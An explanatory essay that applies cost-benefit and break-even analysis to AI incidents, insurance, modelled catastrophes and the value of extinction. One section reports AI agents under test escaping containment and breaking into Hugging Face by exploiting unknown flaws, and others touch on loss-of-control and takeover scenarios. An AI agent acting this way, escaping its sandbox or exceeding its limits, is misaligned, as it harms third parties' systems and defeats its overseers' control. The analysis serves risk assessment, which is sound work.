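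Despite the gap, both methods supported the same decisions in Thailand. Over 1996–2004, a hectare of shrimp farm earned about $1,100 to $1,200 in present value, and restoring a hectare of mangroves on an abandoned farm cost about $8,800 to $9,300. Barbier valued the mangroves' fish, forest products and storm protection at $68,000 to $82,000 per hectare with older methods, including replacement cost, and at $10,000 to $12,000 with improved ones. Both totals exceeded the shrimp earnings and the cost of restoration. If restoration had cost $20,000 per hectare, replacement cost would have supported it but damages avoided would not. Even at the actual cost, restoration would at best break even at the bottom of the confidence interval for storm damage, where the total value falls to roughly $7,400 to $9,100.

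### When people would pay more than the expected damage

Barbier notes that people on a stormy coast would want less variation in their losses as well as lower losses on average. The value of the mangroves should therefore include a "risk premium", the amount people would pay on top of the expected damage to remove the uncertainty. Barbier doesn't estimate this premium, and says the right one for vulnerable people who face irreversible losses is proving hard to find.

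The premium exists because losing a dollar hurts more when a household has fewer left. A standard way to model this is to assume that each halving of a household's wealth reduces its wellbeing by the same amount. On this assumption, a household with $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 would pay $10.05 to remove the risk, only five cents more than the expected loss of $10. If the same 1% chance were of losing $90,000, the expected loss would be $900, but the household would pay about $2,280. Valuing prevention at $900 would leave out more than half of its worth to the household.

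An analyst can also count the same caution twice by choosing pessimistic probabilities to be on the safe side and then adding a risk premium.

Whether society needs to add a premium depends on whether people can share the loss. Suppose 10,000 households each face the 1% chance of losing $90,000, and their risks are unrelated. About 100 of them will suffer the loss in a typical year, and a common fund could compensate them if every household paid in about $900. But if all 10,000 rely on the same AI system and a single failure causes them all to suffer the loss, they will need $900 million in a year when the fund has collected $9 million.

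## What have AI incidents cost, and how large are the modelled catastrophes?

The hospital network's losses are hypothetical. Most records of real AI incidents only count events, and the few that give dollar figures cover only some kinds of loss. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) reports that nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents, because no consistent system exists for tracking them. The trillion-dollar figures cited in arguments about AI policy come from models of events that haven't happened.

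### Counting incidents

The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, an average rise of 59% a year. The business insurer Allianz Commercial cited these figures in a November 2026 report on AI losses, according to the news site IT-Online. *Understanding AI Risk* (2026), by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compares four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. It estimates growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to the Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, the annual count would grow nearly fourfold at the lower rate and elevenfold at the higher.

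Eling warns that these figures are not estimates of insured losses, partly because reporting habits and the databases' coverage have changed. If exactly 1,000 incidents happened every year, and journalists and volunteers noticed 18% of them in one year and 45% two years later, the count would rise from 180 to 450. This would almost match MIT's trend without any increase in danger.

Wider use of AI also raises the incident count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. MIT's count rose by 48% that year. If spending were a good measure of use, the number of incidents per unit of use would have fallen by more than 60%. Spending is only a rough measure, since many incidents involve criminals or ordinary consumers. A firm deciding whether to deploy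 one more agent needs this rate, but a government budgeting for the harm needs the total, which can rise even as the rate falls.

A count also gives every incident the same weight, whether it is a chatbot's false claim about a politician or the deletion of a company's live database. If a lending model wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 of its 10 million applicants, it harms 10,000 people, but an incident database may record only one incident. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates the recorded incidents, while lawsuits are concentrated on intellectual property. Ranking the harms of AI by incidents would therefore produce a different list from ranking them by lawsuits.

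When small incidents are under-reported more than large ones, the recorded total cost is too low but the average cost per incident is too high. Suppose that 1,000 incidents cost $10,000 each and another 10 cost $5 million each, for a total of $60 million. A database that includes all the large incidents but only 5% of the small ones would contain 60 incidents costing $50.5 million. Its total would be 16% too low, but its average of about $840,000 per incident would be 14 times the true average. An analyst who tried to correct for under-reporting by multiplying that average by the true number of incidents would estimate a total of about $850 million.

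### What insurers and police have recorded

The insurer Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including claims over vehicle accidents and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. IT-Online reports that "these cases" could cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total, but *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives $100 million as the possible cost of each case. For a dozen cases, the two figures would differ by more than $1 billion.

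AI accounts for a small share of what commercial insurers pay out. Allianz says it wouldn't rank among their top 20 causes of loss, though businesses ranked it their second-biggest worry in the company's 2026 risk survey. Allianz's explanation for the low ranking is that most AI losses are hidden, and Michael Daum, who runs its centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". If an employee uses a chatbot without permission and sends a client bad advice, for example, the insurer may record a professional liability claim and never learn that AI was involved.

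He may be right, but Allianz sells insurance, and customers buy more of it when they think losses are larger than they look. The claims would look the same if AI had so far caused little insured damage. Other insurers' records can't settle the question yet either. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, studied AI losses by surveying its members' opinions because it had no market data on claims.

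Even when an insurer knows that AI was involved, it still has to work out how much of the loss AI caused. Allianz sorts the cases into four groups, and each has a different baseline:

| Allianz's category | Example | What would have happened without the AI failure or misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle in its blind spot | Perhaps no crash, unless the driver would have missed the vehicle too |
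| Related | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about AI | The same lawsuit, since no AI system needs to fail |
| Accelerated | Criminals use a deepfake to commit fraud | Perhaps a similar fraud by telephone or email |
| Dependency | An ordinary outage stops the AI tools that run a warehouse | The same outage, since AI didn't cause it |

Allianz handled a case in which a large retailer depended on AI for forecasting, stock control and warehouse work. An outage unrelated to AI took down the platform, and the distribution centres went back to paper. Staff picked the wrong products and deliveries ran late. Daum says the reliance on AI contributed more to the losses than the outage did. More accurate AI would not have prevented any of the harm, but a tested manual procedure might have prevented most of it.

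Hinton cites an FBI figure for the accelerated group, $893 million in losses to Americans from AI-related cybercrime in 2025. If criminals would have caused two thirds of those losses without AI, a tool that kept them from using AI could have prevented at most about $300 million. Most of the crimes behind the FBI's figure are not among MIT's 453 incidents, so dividing $893 million by 453 would not give the average cost of an incident.

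Legal settlements are larger, but they are payments from one party to another. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic is using its own money to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement. The size of a settlement depends on the law and each side's chances in court as well as on the harm.

Financial records leave out most of the value of lost lives. An analyst at the research firm Gartner thinks that deaths worldwide in which AI played some part could pass 2,000 by the end of 2026, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Romanian news site Digi24. At $10 million per statistical life, 2,000 deaths would be a loss of $20 billion, more than 20 times the FBI's figure. But Gartner's estimate includes deaths to which AI contributed only slightly. If one in 20 of these people would have lived had the AI system worked properly, the loss from AI failures would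 be $1 billion.

Alfi and Cone, of the consultancy Oxford Economics, propose a standard way to record such costs, starting with American finance. They drafted it with HCLTech, a technology services company. For each incident, a firm would record what went wrong, why, which kind of AI it was using and in which part of the business, and the direct and indirect costs. If a bank's AI placed a mistaken order, the trading loss would be direct, and the cost of staff time or departing customers might be indirect. This would make incidents easier to compare, but the bank's costs still wouldn't be the same as society's, because whoever took the other side of the trade may gain what the bank lost. Nobody has yet tested the framework with people in the industry.

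### Intrusions by agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that they used previously unknown software flaws. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Since July, other leading developers have disclosed cases of agents exceeding the limits set for them.

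If 700 people had done this, it would have been a major crime. Yet reports of the attack describe little or no financial damage. An analyst who looked only at the outcome would value preventing it at the cost of investigating the break-in and closing the security holes, say $2 million across both companies.

That is too low if the same conduct could easily have ended worse. Allianz's claims data suggest that an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that gets as far as stealing and encrypting data can cost 1,000 times as much as one that defenders contain early. Suppose that 99 in 100 break-ins by AI agents cost $2 million and the other one costs $2 billion. The average is about $22 million, so a measure that prevents mild and severe break-ins equally should be credited with that amount for each one it prevents. If only 1 in 1,000 costs $2 billion, the average falls to about $4 million. The Hugging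 Face attack is weak evidence about which rate is closer to the truth, because a low-cost break-in is the likely result either way.

The attack also gave OpenAI and everyone else useful information, which they might not have gained if a measure had prevented it. The credit for preventing an intrusion therefore depends on how the developer prevents it. Suppose a $2 million break-in leads a developer to fix its containment, and the fix cuts the chance of a later $1 billion incident from 2% to 1%. The fix is worth $10 million. If the developer had avoided the break-in by cancelling the test, it would have saved $2 million but kept the flaw. Stronger containment during the test would have been better, provided that the developer could still see the agents trying to get out.

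I would therefore treat these intrusions mainly as evidence about probabilities. They show that agents can break into real companies' systems without anyone telling them to, but not how often agents would do so in ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards differ from those in a test. An analyst who has already listed "agents escape and cause a catastrophe" as a separate scenario should leave that catastrophe out of the value of preventing an intrusion.

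### From 9/11 to a trillion-dollar AI disaster

An incident database that contains no catastrophes can't be used to estimate what one would cost, so estimates of very large losses have to come from other sources. A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. Even if the chance of one were 50% a year, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of three years passing without any.

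Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. In their account, frightened insurers stop covering anything involving AI. Businesses then stop using it, regulators clamp down and investors pull out.

Their precedent is the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2026 dollars, they put the total cost at about $150 billion, including $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property. They attribute most of the rest to consumers changing their behaviour out of fear. Insurers added to the losses by excluding terrorism from their policies. Bank loans required terrorism cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines grounded aircraft until the government stepped in.

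The 9/11 attacks are good evidence that the reaction to a disaster can cost more than the disaster itself, but not that the total could reach trillions of dollars. The total cost of 9/11 was about 2.7 times the direct loss of life and property. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total cost of about $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30. Trout and colleagues get their larger numbers by comparing AI disasters with modelled cyberattacks, some of which would cost North America and Europe trillions of dollars in GDP over five years. The case for losses that large therefore relies on analogies with 9/11 for how the reaction adds to the cost and with modelled cyberattacks for the size of the loss.

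An AI disaster may have wider effects than 9/11. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one model could hit thousands of firms at once. They cite estimates that the leading AI companies account for roughly three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the launch of ChatGPT, so a collapse of confidence in AI would make many people poorer.

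But the baseline matters here as much as it did for the hospital. Trout and colleagues discuss the possibility that investment in AI is a bubble. If investors would have pulled out two years later anyway, preventing the disaster would avoid only the cost of the crash coming two years early.

GDP is also an imperfect measure of loss. It counts the rebuilding of a burnt data centre as output but leaves out the deaths caused by the fire. Adding lost GDP to direct damage can double-count losses, since much of a data centre's value is the income it would have earned. With annual US GDP of $30 trillion, a loss of $3 trillion over five years is only about 2% of what the country would produce in that time.

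The 9/11 figures put a low value on deaths. They count $14 billion for nearly 3,000 deaths, or less than $5 million each. At $10 million per statistical life, the deaths would be valued at about $30 billion. The difference hardly matters when most of the loss is economic disruption, but it would matter in a pandemic. Trout and colleagues put the direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone, and offer this as a reference point for AI-assisted bioterrorism. This is also an analogy, since the virus spread without help from AI.

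Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would profit if businesses bought more AI insurance. The company also produced the report's estimate that $200 billion of American GDP over a decade depends on insurers handling AI well. The other contributors include staff of insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the report says that contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim. These affiliations are a reason to check the multiplier before using it, though they don't make the estimates wrong.

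### Prices for losing control

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts dollar figures on events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They read 130 works on AI risk and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost. Four of these end in human extinction. The others are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a large war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

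For half of the 12 scenarios, the modellers found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event. If AI caused a long blackout in a scenario, for instance, they could look for research on what such a blackout would cost. For the other half, they made what they call back-of-the-envelope calculations, adding assumptions about where the event would happen and how large it would be. Nobody has observed a loss of control on this scale, so the figures rest on comparisons with other disasters or on the modellers' assumptions.

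The results range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The highest is for extinction, and is close to the $600 trillion value that the American judge Richard Posner gave it in 2004. The lowest is about 20 times the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use for a national-level event. They adapted that threshold from a US government assessment of threats to the country.

The chart of these results makes the scenarios look more alike than they are. It uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which $550 trillion scores 100 and $30 billion scores 71, although the larger loss is more than 18,000 times the smaller. The error bars show how much the available estimates of a scenario differ, so a bar would be short if several researchers relied on the same wrong assumption.

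The chart plots severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, against persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both because the scenarios rarely included enough detail about persistence to price it separately. They argue that the two are nearly equivalent in these cases. But a blackout that costs $500 billion in one month and a slow corruption of public records that costs $500 billion over thirty years would appear at the same point, even though someone deciding between prevention and repair needs to know which to expect.

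Stix and colleagues dropped 28 scenarios because the descriptions were too vague to price, and they excluded the gradual loss of human power to AI because it was too uncertain. Extinction was easy to include because the outcome is clear-cut. Even a very large loss can therefore be missing from the chart because it is hard to describe. The method also assumes that worse events cost more money. That is usually true within one country, but a disaster that kills a million poor people can destroy less income than one that closes a stock exchange for a month. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work could measure effects on health or wellbeing instead.

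The loss estimates were deliberately published without probabilities, so they can't be used on their own to calculate what any safeguard is worth. A measure that cut the annual chance of an event by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $3 million a year at the bottom of the range and $55 billion a year at the top, so a government could plausibly defend almost any budget by choosing a scenario.

### What insurance covers

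Most AI risks have no separate insurance price, which might have been a better guide than a scenario because insurers have money at stake when they judge a risk. According to the insurance broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, October 2026). A firm with silent cover pays one premium for all its liabilities, and nobody can tell how much of it is for AI.

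Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. Insurers won't necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and may never use this one. If insurers start using the exclusions widely, AI losses will begin to disappear from claims data, and recorded claims could fall even while losses rise, because firms don't usually claim for things their policies exclude.

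Companies can buy AI insurance, but only in modest amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's reported cover would pay for 3% of a $10 billion liability.

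Anthropic makes a similar point in the documents for its 2026 stock market listing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor, Jay Ritter, saying that long lists are common. The quoted warning doesn't give the size or probability of such an incident, and an incident could fit the description without threatening humanity. Trout and colleagues think that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would already strain private insurers, and that much larger ones would need governments to pay.

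Low limits mostly show how much insurers can afford to lose, or how unsure they are, so we can't infer from them that insurers expect enormous losses. An insurer could face thousands of claims at once, like the common fund for households that all rely on one AI system. Insurers also avoid risks they can't estimate. Eling thinks they can cover errors with a clear cause and a limited cost, but that failures hitting many organisations at once, unclear responsibility and extreme events with little history are much harder to insure.

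The people who comment on this market also have a financial interest in it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step". It represents the companies that buy insurance and earns money by arranging cover. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the billions of dollars of cover that AI companies want aren't available anywhere, a claim that could bring Testudo customers. Insurers do have some incentive not to understate a risk, since they would lose money on it.

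Even an accurate premium reflects only the part of a loss that the policy covers. The hospital network's loss from a deletion is $50 million if it can restore the records. According to Digi24, cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury, so this example assumes that the network's policy won't pay for the $12 million of harm from delayed treatment or the $4 million from wrong treatment. That leaves $34 million for restoring records, repeating tests and paying extra staff. If the policy has a limit of $25 million, the insurer pays half the total loss.

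The safeguard would cut the annual probability of a deletion from 4% to 1%, and the insurer's expected annual payments from $1 million to $250,000. Before overheads and profit, the insurer could cut the premium by $750,000 a year. The safeguard costs $1 million a year, so a network that considered only its insurance bill would reject it, even though it would prevent $1.5 million of expected losses a year.

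## How can prevention be judged when nobody knows the probability?

The hospital network's safeguard cuts the chance of a deletion from 4% to 1%, but both numbers are assumed for the example. A real network would have little idea of either. The Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* uses economists' distinction between risks, whose probabilities people can quantify, and vaguer threats. It places the dangers of AI among the vaguer threats.

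Analysts can use break-even analysis to make a decision without estimating the probability of an incident. They work out how much a measure would have to reduce that probability to be worth its cost, then consider whether a reduction that large is plausible.

### The formula

Suppose a measure costs C a year and lowers the annual probability of an incident from p₀ to p₁. If the incident would cause a loss of L either way, the measure's benefit is (p₀ − p₁) × L. It breaks even when the benefit equals the cost:

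(p₀ − p₁) × L = C

Dividing both sides by L gives:

**reduction in annual probability needed = annual cost ÷ loss**

The hospital's safeguard costs $1 million a year. If a deletion would cost $50 million, the safeguard has to cut the annual probability of one by 2 percentage points to justify its cost. If the records could never be recovered and the loss were $230 million, a cut of about 0.43 points would be enough. An engineer who thinks the reduction is between 2.5 and 4 points can recommend the safeguard in both cases without choosing an exact figure.

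An analyst who valued the loss at the $20 million replacement cost would need the safeguard to reduce the probability of loss by 5 percentage points. The baseline probability is only 4%, so even a perfect safeguard would not justify its cost at that valuation.

The network can solve the same equation for any other unknown. If it knows how often deletions happen but not how well the safeguard works, it can solve for the share of deletions the safeguard would have to prevent.

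| Unknown | Calculation | Loss of $50 million | Loss of $230 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in annual probability | cost ÷ loss | 2 points | 0.43 points |
| Share of deletions prevented, if the baseline is 4% | cost ÷ (baseline × loss) | 50% | 11% |
| Baseline probability, if the safeguard prevents 75% of deletions | cost ÷ (75% × loss) | 2.7% | 0.58% |

If the loss is unknown, the analyst divides the safeguard's cost by the reduction in probability to find the loss at which the safeguard breaks even. With a reduction of 3 percentage points, that loss is about $33 million. This is more than the replacement cost but less than the full damages of $50 million, so the two methods led to opposite decisions.

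Solving for break-even effectiveness is useful for laws and policies because nobody has much evidence about how well they work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of such measures as uncertain and survey 24 American experts to find the most promising ones. Suppose a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour would cost $200 million a year, and a $100 billion cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening each year. The law would have to prevent one in five such attacks to justify its cost. Experts who couldn't name a percentage might still have a view on whether it would prevent that many.

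### Prevention, mitigation and response

Jackson and Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. According to a summary on RAND's topic page *September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, the report explores "what must be true" for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson writes that the report's scenarios came from analogies with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and that the costs of these scenarios ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more. He puts even the largest scenarios well below a national or global catastrophe.

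The break-even threshold for prevention varies widely with the size of the loss. A government programme that costs $100 million a year would break even against a $5 billion incident if it reduced the annual probability by 2 percentage points. Against incidents that cost $5 million each, it would have to prevent 20 a year, so the threshold is a number of incidents rather than a probability.

The break-even condition also depends on the type of measure. Prevention makes an incident less likely, so it breaks even if it reduces the probability by enough. Mitigation and response make an incident less harmful, so they break even only if incidents are common enough. For the hospital, backups that the agent can't reach would reduce the loss from a deletion from $230 million to $50 million, saving $180 million. If the backups cost $1.8 million a year, they break even when the annual chance of a deletion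 is 1% ($1.8 million ÷ $180 million). The hospital can therefore justify them if it believes that deletions happen more than once a century, even if it doesn't know how to prevent one or how much any measure would reduce the risk.

Once the network has those backups, it could also keep the fast contractor on call, which would cut the loss from $50 million to $27 million. At $500,000 a year, the arrangement is worth buying if the chance of a deletion is above about 2.2%. It is therefore worth buying at the 4% baseline, but not if the network has already installed the safeguard, because the chance is then 1%.

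Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly connected. If that is true of AI systems, safeguards can reduce the probability of an incident only so far, and analysts should be suspicious of a measure that has to prevent 95% of incidents to break even. It also strengthens the case for mitigation measures such as backups, which are worth more when deletions keep happening.

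### What American guidance recommends

American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which the White House budget office brought back in 2025, recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when an agency can't quantify benefits or costs that are likely to be important. The agency works out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. It should also explain which unquantified effects matter most.

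For example, suppose a rule on AI in power stations would cost $300 million a year and prevent $220 million a year in losses that the agency can measure. To justify the cost, its other benefits would have to be worth at least $80 million a year. The circular's question is about the value of those benefits, but the agency can convert that value into a probability. If the main unquantified benefit is a lower chance of a $40 billion blackout, the rule would have to reduce the annual chance by at least 0.2 percentage points.

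This makes break-even analysis a supplement to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An agency that can estimate a benefit is still expected to do so.

A separate document, Circular A-94, covers government spending, such as funding for AI safety research. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also revoked the 2023 version of this circular and restored the 1992 version, which has a standard discount rate of 7% a year after inflation. A high rate makes research harder to justify, because the government pays for it years before any benefit arrives. At 7%, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent $19.7 billion in losses ten years later to break even, compared with $12.2 billion at 2%.

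### A $10 billion research programme

A second RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), examines a programme of that size. Some illustrative arithmetic, separate from RAND's, shows what might have to be true for the programme to pay off. The arithmetic ignores discounting to keep the numbers simple.

If the only benefit were a lower chance of a $3 trillion disaster, the research would have to reduce that chance by a third of a percentage point to justify its cost. The government pays once, so this is the total reduction needed over all the years the research has an effect. A reader who thinks such disasters cannot happen will see no value in this benefit.

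The programme could also pay for itself without averting a catastrophe, by preventing 2,000 incidents that would have cost $5 million each. But this looks difficult given the losses recorded so far. The FBI counted $893 million in losses from AI-related cybercrime in 2025, and preventing a tenth of that every year would take 112 years to recover the programme's $10 billion cost. Anyone who defends the programme on these grounds has to argue that losses will grow or that most go unrecorded.

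Better research might also make AI more useful by making it more reliable. A hospital that trusts an AI system to read scans, for example, may use it for more patients. If greater reliability produced net gains equal to a thirtieth of 1% of one year's American GDP, that alone would cover the $10 billion. It would be hard to show afterwards, though, that the research had caused the gain.

### The benefits that prevention gives up

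A preventive measure can also stop people from using AI in ways that would have helped them. Those forgone benefits are part of its cost:

**reduction in annual probability needed = (annual cost + annual benefits forgone) ÷ loss**

Suppose the hospital's safeguard makes staff wait for approval before routine maintenance, and the delays cost $500,000 a year. To break even, the safeguard now has to reduce the chance of a $50 million loss by 3 percentage points, which is exactly the reduction it provides. If the delays cost any more, the network would be better off without the safeguard.

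Forgone benefits can be much larger than a measure's budget. Suppose a government could reduce the risk of a $3 trillion disaster either by spending $1 billion on testing or by delaying new AI models for a year, which would cost the economy 1% of GDP, or $300 billion. To break even, the testing has to reduce the probability of the disaster by 0.033 percentage points, and the delay has to reduce it by 10. Anyone who puts the total risk at 5% should reject the delay on these numbers, because it can't reduce the risk by more than 5 points.

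People often disagree about what would be lost by pausing AI research. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to halt research on the most advanced models for a couple of years. Its columnist argues that current AI could still produce years of innovation and growth as companies build more data centres. If so, the loss from a pause would be only what newer models would have added in the meantime, not all the benefits of AI.

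Pausing AI development could still cause large losses. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* lists faster science and better medicine among the hopes for powerful AI. Patients who die before a delayed treatment arrives never benefit from it. If a year's delay meant 10,000 more deaths, the loss would be $100 billion at $10 million per statistical life. An analyst who counts the lives that a pause might save should count these deaths too.

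Jackson argues that a country which adopts AI later but handles incidents better could overtake the leader. In his illustration, the later country's costs are 5% lower. Waiting for better safeguards makes much more sense when incidents already consume most of the gains, because a 5% saving is then worth more. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and $90 billion in costs. The leader gains $10 billion a year, while the later country gains $14.5 billion. If the later country starts three years behind, it catches up in just under seven years. If the costs were only $10 billion, the same 5% saving would be worth $0.5 billion a year, and catching up would take 540 years.

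Some preventive measures have little downside. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for policies that would have low costs or clear benefits even if the severe risks turned out to be unlikely, and that would not slow the spread of existing AI. Such policies have low break-even thresholds, and the threshold can even be zero. If backups cost $1.8 million a year and save $2 million a year in ordinary disk failures, the hospital should buy them whether or not an agent ever deletes anything.

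### Thresholds that are too easy to pass

Calculating a break-even threshold doesn't show that a measure meets it. Platypus Economics uses airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car, to introduce the economics of preventing deaths. At a price of $400 and a value of $10 million per statistical life, an airbag breaks even if it lowers the total risk of death over the car's lifetime by 1 in 25,000. Crash records from millions of cars can show whether it does, but there are no such records for a national AI disaster. If a policy cut the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.67%, detecting the difference would take thousands of years of data.

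Without data, people tend to judge a threshold by how small it looks. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points is impossible if the baseline is 0.005%, even though it sounds easy to achieve. The analyst should therefore always report both the reduction in points and the share of incidents that the measure has to prevent at several baselines.

A more serious problem is that an advocate can justify almost any cost by naming a large enough loss. Against the $550 trillion that Stix and colleagues estimated for human extinction, a measure costing $10 billion a year has to reduce the annual probability by only 1 in 55,000. Few people could say with confidence that a given safety programme wouldn't do that. (If the expected loss is infinite, the threshold falls to zero and the method stops working altogether.)

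But the same arithmetic would justify a hundred different programmes, at a total cost of $1 trillion a year. To be worth that much, they would together have to reduce the annual probability of extinction by 0.18 percentage points. If the baseline is 0.1%, they can't all be worth the money, even though each seemed to pass easily on its own. One remedy is to compare programmes with each other. A government with $10 billion to spend should choose the one it expects to reduce the risk most. The size of the loss doesn't affect that choice, because it is the same for every programme.

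Small probabilities can also count against a measure. Suppose a rule slows down careful AI companies and lets a reckless one take the lead. If that raised the annual chance of extinction by 1 in 55,000, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. Someone who can't rule out a reduction in risk that small usually can't rule out an increase that small either. Fist and colleagues try to limit this danger by requiring that a policy not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.

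### Finding the disagreement

The best defence of break-even analysis is that it can show people what they disagree about. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". A government can learn little from these two statements about how much to spend on prevention.

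Suppose the government is considering a defence that costs $1 billion a year against an attack that would cost $300 billion. To be worth buying, the defence has to reduce the annual probability of an attack by at least a third of a percentage point. Someone who puts that probability at 50% should support the defence if it would stop at least one attack in 150, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should support it only if it would stop at least two in three. If the probability is below a third of 1%, even a perfect defence would not be worth the price. So two people can disagree by a factor of 100 about the danger and still both favour a defence that stops two in three attacks. If they disagree about buying it, they may be disagreeing about how well it works.

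They might instead disagree about the damage. Suppose a sceptic accepts that agents could get out of control but expects engineers to contain them after $3 billion of losses. For that sceptic, the defence would have to reduce the probability by 33 percentage points to be worthwhile. More research into how often agents misbehave might not change the sceptic's mind.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes narrowing that kind of dispute by having the US government put the most severe AI risks through the exercise that insurers already do for terrorist attacks. Insurers could estimate the losses from a specified attack without agreeing on how likely it is, and the government could use their estimates to calculate a break-even probability. The estimates would be least useful for valuing deaths, because insurance policies may pay far less than people would have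 given up to stay alive.

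## How are mass death and human extinction given a monetary value?

To value a lower risk of death, analysts use the same calculation whether people would die in car crashes or from an AI-engineered virus:

**benefit = people at risk × reduction in each person's risk × value of a statistical life**

At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP per head is about $86,000 a year, according to Gilson. If everyone in the United States faced this risk, removing it would be worth more than the country produces in a year.

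People could spread the payment over many years, though, since it would protect the rest of their lives, about 40 more years for an average American. Paying $100,000 over 20 years would take about 6% of GDP per person each year, or about 12% over ten years.

### The price of extinction

Replacement cost can't put a value on extinction, because nobody would be left to replace anything or benefit from the replacement. The remaining method is to value the damages avoided. Richard Posner's $600 trillion estimate comes from his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) lists the book among works that use the value of life to argue for spending a lot to avoid such risks.

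Posner's figure is low by the standards of American regulators. About 6.4 billion people were alive in 2004, so the figure comes to roughly $94,000 per person, and less if it includes anything for people not yet born. Valuing only the 340 million people in the United States at $10 million each would give $3.4 quadrillion.

A world total is harder to justify, because poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. If the value of a statistical life worldwide averages a sixth of the American figure, roughly in line with average incomes, the total for 8.2 billion people is about $14 quadrillion, more than 20 times Posner's figure. An analyst who objects to putting a lower value on poorer people's lives could use $10 million for everyone and get $82 quadrillion.

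Nobody could pay or receive any of these sums, so they are useful only when an analyst multiplies them by a small change in probability. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in a million would be worth $600 million at Posner's figure and $14 billion at the income-adjusted one.

### A $400 billion programme

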